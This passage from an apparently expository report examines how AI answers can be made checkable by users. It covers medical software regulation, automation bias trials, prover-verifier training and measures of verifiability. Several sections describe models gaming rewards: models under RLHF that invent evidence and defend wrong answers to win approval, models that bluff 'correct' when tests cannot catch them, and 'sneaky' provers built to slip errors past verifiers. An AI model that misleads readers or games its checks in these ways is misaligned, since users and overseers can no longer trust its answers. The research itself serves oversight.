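| | Previous year | Year with checked materials |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark, first half (no materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 |
| Average mark, second half (materials) | 34.12 | 34.85 |
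| Students below 30 marks, first half | 6 | 16 |
| Students below 30 marks, second half | 20 | 9 |

Marks rose slightly in the second half and fell in the first, a relative gain of 2.34 marks for the second half. About three quarters of this gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The share of marks below 30, an important grade boundary, fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first half. The median and the top marks barely changed. Dang and Nguyen suggest that weaker students gained most because they are the least able to check AI material.

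The study does not show that the checking caused the gain. No group received the same materials unchecked, so the extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students anyway. Nearly half of the change at the grade boundary came from worse results in the first half. Students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second, although Dang and Nguyen found no clear sign of this. The average gain depended on a few very low marks in the earlier year, but the change at the boundary remained when Dang and Nguyen removed those marks.

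In interviews and feedback from 36 students, trust depended on who had checked the answer. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Some said the label marking answers as checked led them to ask deeper questions, while another stopped waiting for mistakes and relaxed. Relaxing is reasonable only while the checking remains thorough. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless, and recommend recording who checked what and when.

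Producing and checking the materials took about two and a half hours in total, or less than two minutes per student. The same approach could work for common questions about taxes or medicines. It would not work for the owner's lamp order, because one person would have to pay the expert's whole fee.

### Taking a step that the user can undo

If the owner has to order now, the assistant can look for a decision that would do little harm if the forecast were wrong. Suppose the supplier charges $20 a lamp for the full 10,400, or $21 a lamp for one month's supply of 800. Ordering 800 lamps first would cost $800 more than buying them at the bulk price. If demand turned out to be half the forecast, the full order would leave the owner with 5,200 unsold lamps that had cost $104,000.

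The rule for when a check is worth making also applies here. If the unsold lamps would be worthless, ordering a month's supply first is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* > 800 / 104,000 ≈ 0.8%

where *p* is the chance that demand will be that low and *d* the chance that one month of sales would reveal it. The owner still cannot check the forecast, but they can check the prices and ask whether the bulk offer will still be open in a month. The small order would not protect them against a slump that began in the summer.

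Waiting to check an answer is sometimes riskier than acting on it. Someone with signs of a stroke may suffer permanent harm while they look for a second opinion. Calling an ambulance unnecessarily does far less harm than calling one late, so the assistant should tell them to call at once.

### A law about who can check

US law makes a similar distinction between people who can check a recommendation and people who can't. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria:

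1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or gives recommendations about them.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

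Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third criterion, even if it explains them well. Failing it doesn't make the software illegal. The FDA applies its other policies to such software and does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA's January 2026 guidance contained nothing new about health chatbots or symptom checkers for the public.

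So the law sorts people by licence rather than by what they can check. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA counts dentists, social workers and speech-language pathologists as health professionals. Some of them may know less about a blood pressure drug than a patient who has taken it for years. But a licence is easy to confirm, while the earlier table of users and checks would be hard to turn into a legal test.

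To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, and the professionals and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical tests
- the facts about this patient that matter to the recommendation, including anything missing or unexpected

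The guidance also advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, so that professionals do not have to search through too much detail. These are recommendations, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

Two of the FDA's examples show the difference this information makes. One program lists treatment options for advanced kidney disease, names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match each option and reports missing data. It can qualify for the exemption. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, does not qualify because the doctor cannot open the full reports or see which studies best match the patient.

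Software for urgent, critical decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA therefore still regulates alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as devices. It also regulates programs that predict a patient's risk of heart problems over the next 24 hours, though it may leave those that predict long-term risk unregulated.

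The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it says increases when people are in a hurry. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004. Covington adds that the FDA has still not defined which decisions count as time-critical.

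### Doctors who could have checked

The fourth criterion is whether software enables a professional to review its reasons. It does not require anyone to do so, and doctors miss AI errors even when they have time and other sources at hand.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional references. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians.

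Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. The difference on the flawed cases alone was probably larger than these averages show, because the second group also received three correct recommendations. Use of ChatGPT was voluntary, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

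The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so urgency alone does not explain the errors. This suggests that Cooley is wrong to use the age of the FDA's source as a reason to doubt automation bias. It also suggests that the FDA may be too confident about decisions that are not urgent. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

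Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Software that reads mammograms would fail the first criterion and stay regulated, but the experiment is still relevant because these specialists were looking at the same image as the supposed AI.

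Giving doctors the reasons for a recommendation may not help them check it. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

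In the essay *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026), an emergency physician, points out that a doctor has to check not only the sources but also whether the AI's conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the particular patient. Judging that may mean reading the studies and working out the answer again, so Ashoo asks what work the AI has saved. The information that the FDA recommends makes sources easier to find and match to a patient, but the doctor still has to judge whether the conclusion is right.

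There is still a case for the exemption. A doctor can also misread a textbook or trust a colleague too easily, and the law treats neither as a medical device. Doctors can examine the patient, order another test and notice when a recommendation doesn't fit, while most patients can do little of this. Regulating every program that a careless doctor might follow would also delay some useful ones.

The FDA could keep the exemption and ask for better evidence that doctors can use the information provided. The guidance already says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could include wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors reject.

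## Training models to write checkable answers

A developer could run a similar test during training and reward the model when people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Most training on human judgements rewards people's approval instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the main model can raise its score just by becoming more convincing.

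### When training rewards approval

Some of the researchers who taught a model to split programs also tested whether this happens. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem.

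People then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF. For the question task, 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
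|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. They had become better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. One such program failed nearly three quarters of the official tests.

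In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the original study's code. It had cut the texts so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model never saw the text. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had no way to learn the right answers, so it could increase its reward only by arguing better.

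Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer main model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original team defended the set-up as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that many developers cut long texts and that people with little time can't check long documents either.

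The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But it shows what a model may learn when its reward can't depend on the facts, as happens when users rate answers they can't check. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80% but made four kinds of misleading language more common. On political questions, for instance, weasel words increased by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

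*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a task in which a model must judge whether a program is correct, and only one of the two answers can be checked. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug. When a buggy program passes the tests, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always gets the reward. If it can find a failing input 30% of the time, an honest attempt to find one gets only 0.3 times as much reward on average.

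The study compared two rewards for saying "buggy". One was given only when a checker confirmed the model's failing input. The other was given at random, as often as the untrained model would have succeeded. The two rewards were equal on average at the start, but training could produce opposite results. The model's failing inputs became valid more often only when the reward depended on the check. A developer who wants checkable answers therefore has to run the checks during training, because rewarding answers merely for including a check doesn't train the model to make the check work.

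### The prover–verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the *prover*, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could check.

The prover, the model that writes the solutions, was at first rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

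The game aims for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Together, the two properties resemble the definition of a checkable answer, with the verifier in place of the user. No real model has either property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for provers and verifiers that came close.

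The prover receives one of two roles in its instructions. In the *helpful* role it should write a right solution that the verifier accepts, and in the *sneaky* role a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. The reward *r* has to satisfy

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any scores *v*₁ and *v*₂

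*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂

So a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing ones get higher rewards. Without the first condition, a helpful prover might get a higher reward for a persuasive wrong answer than for a clumsy right one, which is the problem with rewarding approval.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the game, completeness and soundness both hold if and only if neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, so the proof motivates the training but doesn't guarantee the result.

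Training uses separate problems for the two models and goes in rounds:

1. The starting prover writes many solutions. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
2. The prover practises against this verifier, with a randomly chosen role each time. In the main experiment, practice stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
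3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

### One round with numbers

In one of the problems, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three for $150 and pay $75 each. In a wrong solution from a late round, the steps before and after the division were sensible, but 1,150 ÷ 400 was given as 3.25, which led to four gallons and $100 each.

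Suppose the prover writes four solutions in each role, with the invented scores below. The average score in each group is 1.

| Role | Solution | Verifier's score | Reward that follows the rule | Reward that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right and clear | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Helpful | Wrong but neat | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Helpful | Right but muddled | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong and muddled | −4 | −5 | −1 |
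| Sneaky | Wrong, with one slip in a division | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sneaky | Right and clear | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Sneaky | Wrong and obviously so | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right but muddled | −2 | −5 | −1 |

The fourth column shows the reward when a solution gets the verifier's score if it fits its role and a fixed penalty, here −5, if it does not. The last column is based on each score minus the group's average. For an above-average solution, the reward is this difference if the solution fits its role and the negative of the difference if it does not. Every below-average solution gets −1.

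The reward in the last column breaks the rule, because a correct but muddled solution earns no more than an incorrect, muddled one. It still worked better in practice than the stricter reward, under which the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise which prover had written a solution instead of checking it.

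In the next round, the verifier trains on the solution with the bad division, labelled as wrong. Its training treats the difference between two scores as a probability that the first solution is the right one:

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*V*₁ − *V*₂))

If the verifier gives the clear, correct solution a 5 and the one with the slip a 4, this probability is 73%. If the verifier learns to redo divisions and lowers the second score to 1, the probability rises to 98%, and the sneaky prover has to find another kind of mistake.

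### Why the game needs a sneaky prover

Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that accepts everything will accept every correct solution. Soundness is harder because the verifier must reject every wrong solution a prover could write, and an honest prover would write only some of them.

Suppose a verifier overlooks a rare kind of error that occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary wrong solutions. A sample of 100 wrong solutions has a 90% chance of containing no such error, so testing the verifier on that sample would probably not reveal the flaw. A prover rewarded for getting past the verifier may discover the error and then use it on many problems. Giving the prover a sneaky role makes this happen during training, when the verifier can still learn from it.

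A stronger verifier helps but does not remove the need for this search. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of judges 76–82% of the time, to training with a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. Models exploited the strong verifier's errors less, but throughout training they still received some credit that the panel would not have given.

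Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get better at judging the solutions over successive rounds. This comparison is only weak evidence that the sneaky role helps people, because it comes from a flawed pilot study.

The sneaky role also has drawbacks. One model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, which may be why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. Training also produces a model good at writing subtle errors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to train critics, but a developer should keep it out of any product.

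### What the small verifiers and hurried people could check

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them. The new provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all three kinds of attack after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps they tried. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

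The verifier could also be too small or too large. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Different training settings might have fixed both problems.

In the main human study, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths and solved fewer problems. The game therefore preserved legibility while accuracy rose, but did not clearly make solutions more legible than the starting model's.

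The wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in the pilot, where ten people had a minute for each. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, even though the sneaky prover had been trained only against a small model. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. So the evidence that people can check these solutions is much better for honest mistakes than for deliberate ones.

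### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a prover trained for checkability reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for one trained only for correct answers. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*.

A less accurate model can be the better choice if people can check its answers more easily. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, but people can't check its answers at all and accept all of them. Out of 100 answers, they accept 80 right and 20 wrong. Suppose a more checkable model is right 60% of the time, and people accept 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 57 right and 4 wrong. With the second model they lose 23 right answers and avoid 16 wrong ones, so it is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as accepting a right one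 does good. That is probably true of drug doses but not of ideas for a shop's name.

Newer models show a similar tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Among 12 open models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last on this measure, and accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with usefulness to the weak models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker models.

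Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with three reward models of the kind that developers use in training. The scores barely correlated with how much the reasoning helped a weak model, so ordinary training would do little to encourage reasoning that is easier to follow. The study had no human participants, and what helps a small model continue a calculation may not help a person check it.

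### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier would read. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without restrictions and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this in what they call a *decoupled* game. They first trained a solver for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator had to make a convincing case for a wrong answer. It received the correct answer so that it didn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

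"Faithful" here means only that the translation keeps the solver's final answer. The translation need not show how the solver reached that answer, and a reader can check the answer without knowing how.

The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee point out that this model had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may account for much of the gap. They used small, old models, with Llama 2 as solver and translator.

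The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, which is only half the aim. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human study to test whether people could check them better.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. A useful translation would make those errors easy to see, but the reward gives the translator little reason to do that. The reward is based on the verifier's scores for four translations of each solution, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the solver is wrong, a translation with an above-average score *s* earns −*s*, and one with a below-average score earns −2. For example, scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.0 earn −1.2, −0.4, −2 and −2.

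With four translations, *s* can't exceed about 1.73, so a fairly convincing case for a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one. A translator that could report "I cannot justify this answer" might help readers more, though Kim and Lee did not try this.

### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

A more modest aim is for an answer's wording to show how likely the answer is to be right. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this with *listener-aware fine-tuning*, which accounts for how a listener will react to an answer.

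One model, the speaker, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another, the listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew and removed the actual answer from the text, so that it would have to judge by the wording. They then ranked the outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
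3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The speaker trained on pairs of its own answers to the same question and learned to prefer the one with the better outcome. When both answers were wrong, for instance, it learned to prefer the hesitant one to the confident one.

Five people then judged answers to 100 questions from the model before and after this training. These are the results for the questions whose answers they did not already know:

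| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This result comes from human readers, but it is small and involves only one model. Part of the improvement may have come from the model declining to answer. In automatic tests, it declined about 25% of the time after training, up from less than 1% before.

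The training changed the model's tone without giving readers anything to check. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December, stated 100% confidence and included "Duh" among its reasons. Someone who doesn't know the date can only trust that confidence. An assistant with the same training might sound quite sure that the price cut raised lamp sales by 15%, because its arithmetic was right. Listener-aware training would be useful alongside a check but would work poorly in place of one.

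### Learning from people's actual decisions

In both approaches, a model stands in for the reader during training. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing simulated readers based on real people with simulated readers based on a language model.

Shu and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Readers saw the post with a few hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but no verdict. The 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a small network to predict people's decisions from the post and the hints.

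This network supplied the reward for a model that wrote new hints. If it predicted that a share *q* of people would decide correctly, the reward was

1 + log *q*

with a lower limit of −5. Hints that would lead 90% of people to the right verdict earned about 0.9, those that would lead half of them there earned 0.3, and those that would lead only 10% there earned −1.3.

In a new experiment with 693 people, these hints raised accuracy to an estimated 63.7%. Accuracy reached only 55.1% when the simulated reader had learned from a language model playing a reader, and 51.0% when a language model chose the hints it preferred. The language model was a poor stand-in for people because it was too good at the task. As a reader, it identified 76.4% of the posts correctly, so it could use hints that did not help people.

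Real decisions clearly made better training data here, but it is less clear whether people learned to check. A hint can give away the verdict without stating it. For example, a hint about one AI-written post could quote "pumped but pretty nervous too" as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or "pumped" and "nervous" as informal language, which suggests a person. The trained model may simply have steered people towards its own verdict, which was usually correct. Researchers could test this by checking whether people still follow the hints on posts that the model misjudges.

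### Training for a particular reader

Shu and colleagues use a single simulated reader to represent everyone, with no information about who is reading. An assistant that serves both the shop owner and the data analyst would need to learn what each of them can check.

Some work has adapted training or evaluation to particular readers. *RephQA* (2025) rewards answers to health questions for a reading level near middle school and for using few technical terms. It also tests whether a model can infer the right level from the question. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulates readers of science news, drawn from groups of real participants, and measures what they learn from an article. Neither addresses whether readers can catch an error, and stating a wrong dose in simple words doesn't make it easier to detect unless the reader has something to compare it with.

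No published study seems to have trained a model with different verifiers for different kinds of reader. The following design is therefore a proposal, put together from the results above:

1. A solver writes the answer without any information about the user.
2. A translator receives a short description of the user and adds a check.
3. A separate verifier for each kind of user judges the answer with only the facts, tools and time that such a person would have.
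4. A sneaky translator tries to get wrong answers past each verifier.
5. Real people of each kind regularly judge a sample of right and wrong answers, and developers correct any verifier whose verdicts don't match theirs.

Using models of different sizes is the obvious way to make different verifiers, but it may produce less variety than it seems to. Roytburg and colleagues found that two weak models of different sizes largely agreed on whose reasoning was most useful (a rank correlation of 0.90). A smaller model is worse at reading in most respects, whereas the owner and the analyst are good at different things.

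Giving the verifiers different information would probably be better. The owner's verifier could have the sales records, the holiday dates and a calculator, but no way to run code. The analyst's verifier could run code but not see the holiday dates. If an answer attributes the 15% rise to the price cut and offers only the two averages as a check, the owner's verifier could use the holiday dates to reject it. The analyst's verifier could not, so the translator would have to learn to mark the two unusual weeks or ask for the dates.

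There may be no check that works for some users. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training with their smallest verifier may have failed because it could not check solutions at all. If a verifier for some kind of user keeps accepting wrong answers after many rounds of training, the assistant should offer that user a referral or a cautious step instead.

A more basic objection is that a model verifier may not resemble any real reader. A small model doesn't get tired or skip a paragraph, and telling a large model to behave like a shop owner doesn't remove its knowledge of statistics. The large model also lacks the owner's memory of what happened in the shop. The mathematical guarantees assume that the verifier carries out each check properly, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, people don't always do so.

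The evidence on this objection is mixed. Training against models helped people in the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues and by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, but both tasks suited this approach. People who remember school maths check a solution line by line, much as a small model does, and the trivia players could judge an answer only by its tone. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, where people and models had very different abilities, a model was a poor substitute for human readers. The owner and the analyst seem closer to that case, because what each can check depends on knowledge that the other lacks.

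Data from real people would help, but they are expensive to collect. Shu and colleagues collected decisions on a single task, and matching their number for each of four kinds of user would take about 85,000 decisions in total. Developers could reduce that number by asking people mainly about answers on which the verifiers disagree, such as the lamp answer with its two correct averages. They would also need to ask about some randomly chosen answers, since all the verifiers might accept an error that the shop owner would notice at once.

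## Testing whether answers have become checkable

A developer who trains an assistant to write checkable answers, or changes how it presents them, needs to test whether people can now tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People's satisfaction, their trust in the assistant and how often they end up with the right answer are easier to measure, but all three can improve while people get no better at checking.

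### Why satisfaction, trust and accuracy mislead

A careful reader can score lower on raw accuracy than one who accepts every answer. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. A reader who accepts everything makes the right decision 90% of the time. A more careful reader, who rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, makes the right decision only 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5).

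People's accuracy can also rise just because they accept more of the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an experiment on detecting deception in which people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. People could have been right much more often by following the AI more, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. The analysis therefore separates how well people distinguish good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice in general.

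A different problem with ratings is that readers may find an explanation helpful and still judge the answer badly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard entrance-exam questions in maths and science. Half of the answers were wrong. When readers said that the AI's full reasoning had helped them understand how it got its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A developer who kept only the explanations that readers found helpful would keep the ones that went with worse judgements.

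Confidence is no better as a measure of whether people can check an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that neither satisfaction nor confidence is enough to show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

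Researchers also often measure how many people switch to the AI's answer, or how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this shows how much people rely on AI, but not whether they should. Even studies of appropriate reliance often measure only one of the two possible mistakes. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice and only eight reported how often they rejected right advice.

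### A score that accepting everything cannot raise

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues propose *balanced verifiability*, or v_bal. A reader judges each answer once from the question and answer alone, and once with the model's justification as well, meaning whatever reasoning or explanation the model shows the user.

The verdict from the answer alone sorts the answers into four groups. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share of correct verdicts with the justification:

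v_bal = ¼ (*v*FP + *v*TN + *v*FN + *v*TP)

Here is an invented case with 200 answers, of which 180 are right:

| Group | Answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Answers | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (FP) | Wrong | Accept | 10 | 0.40 |
| True negatives (TN) | Wrong | Reject | 10 | 0.80 |
| False negatives (FN) | Right | Reject | 20 | 0.60 |
| True positives (TP) | Right | Accept | 160 | 0.95 |

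The four shares add up to 2.75, so v_bal is about 0.69. This reader judged 176 of the 200 answers correctly, or 88%. Someone who accepted everything would judge 90% correctly, but their four shares would be 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their v_bal would be 0.50, the same as for someone who rejected everything.

The groups separate mistakes that a justification corrects from mistakes that it causes. In the false positives and false negatives, the reader starts with the wrong verdict and should change it after reading the justification. In the true positives and true negatives, the reader starts with the correct verdict and should keep it. A reader who never changes their mind scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which again averages 0.50, however accurate their initial verdicts were.

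A justification can score high without helping the reader, though. Suppose a reader ignores it, judges every answer afresh each time, and errs at random in 20% of cases. They will be right 80% of the time in every group, so v_bal will be 0.80. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing two justifications of the same answers than for grading one by itself.

### What people and model judges made of justifications

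Zhu and colleagues tried this on 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them. They had about three minutes for each answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 150 and could easily be due to chance, but the justifications did not help much.

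To take part, these students had to pass a test in which they judged similar answers, so they had little need of help, and the study provides little evidence about people who find the maths difficult. Zhu and colleagues also did not divide the students by ability. Three AI models that judged the same answers without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given the justifications, which suggests that weaker judges may benefit more.

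The rest of the study used those three models as judges: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The following results are therefore about what helps models judge answers, and may not apply to people.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training and scale make models more accurate but leave v_bal unchanged or lower, though their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows results for an open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, at different points in its training on school maths problems.

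| Stage of training | Answers right | v_bal | False positives corrected | False negatives corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| After imitating good answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% | 87.2% |
| After learning from preferences | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% | 88.9% |
| Final version | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% | 89.7% |

The final version has a higher v_bal than the first in all eight comparisons, which cover two models and four sets of questions. But most of the gain in the table comes from right answers that became easier to confirm. After the model learned from preferences, the judges caught fewer of the wrong answers that had looked right, perhaps because its faulty solutions had become more fluent. On the other three sets of questions, v_bal rose slightly at this stage, so learning from preferences does not always make answers harder to check.

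Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores. On exam questions from many subjects, OLMo 2 7B was right 56.3% of the time and scored 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 83.3% of the time and scored 0.563. The judges caught 48% of OLMo's wrong answers that had looked right, but only 5% of DeepSeek's.

A stronger model fails mostly on harder questions, where any judge would struggle, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek explains itself worse. The strongest models also left very few wrong answers to study. DeepSeek-V3 got only three of 200 competition maths problems wrong, so half of its score there depended on those three answers. Llama 4 Maverick was right on 90.3% of the same problems and had the highest v_bal of all seven models, 0.833.

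The other models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Grok-4. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, and answers from newer models may be easier or harder to check.

### Changing the wording and adding information

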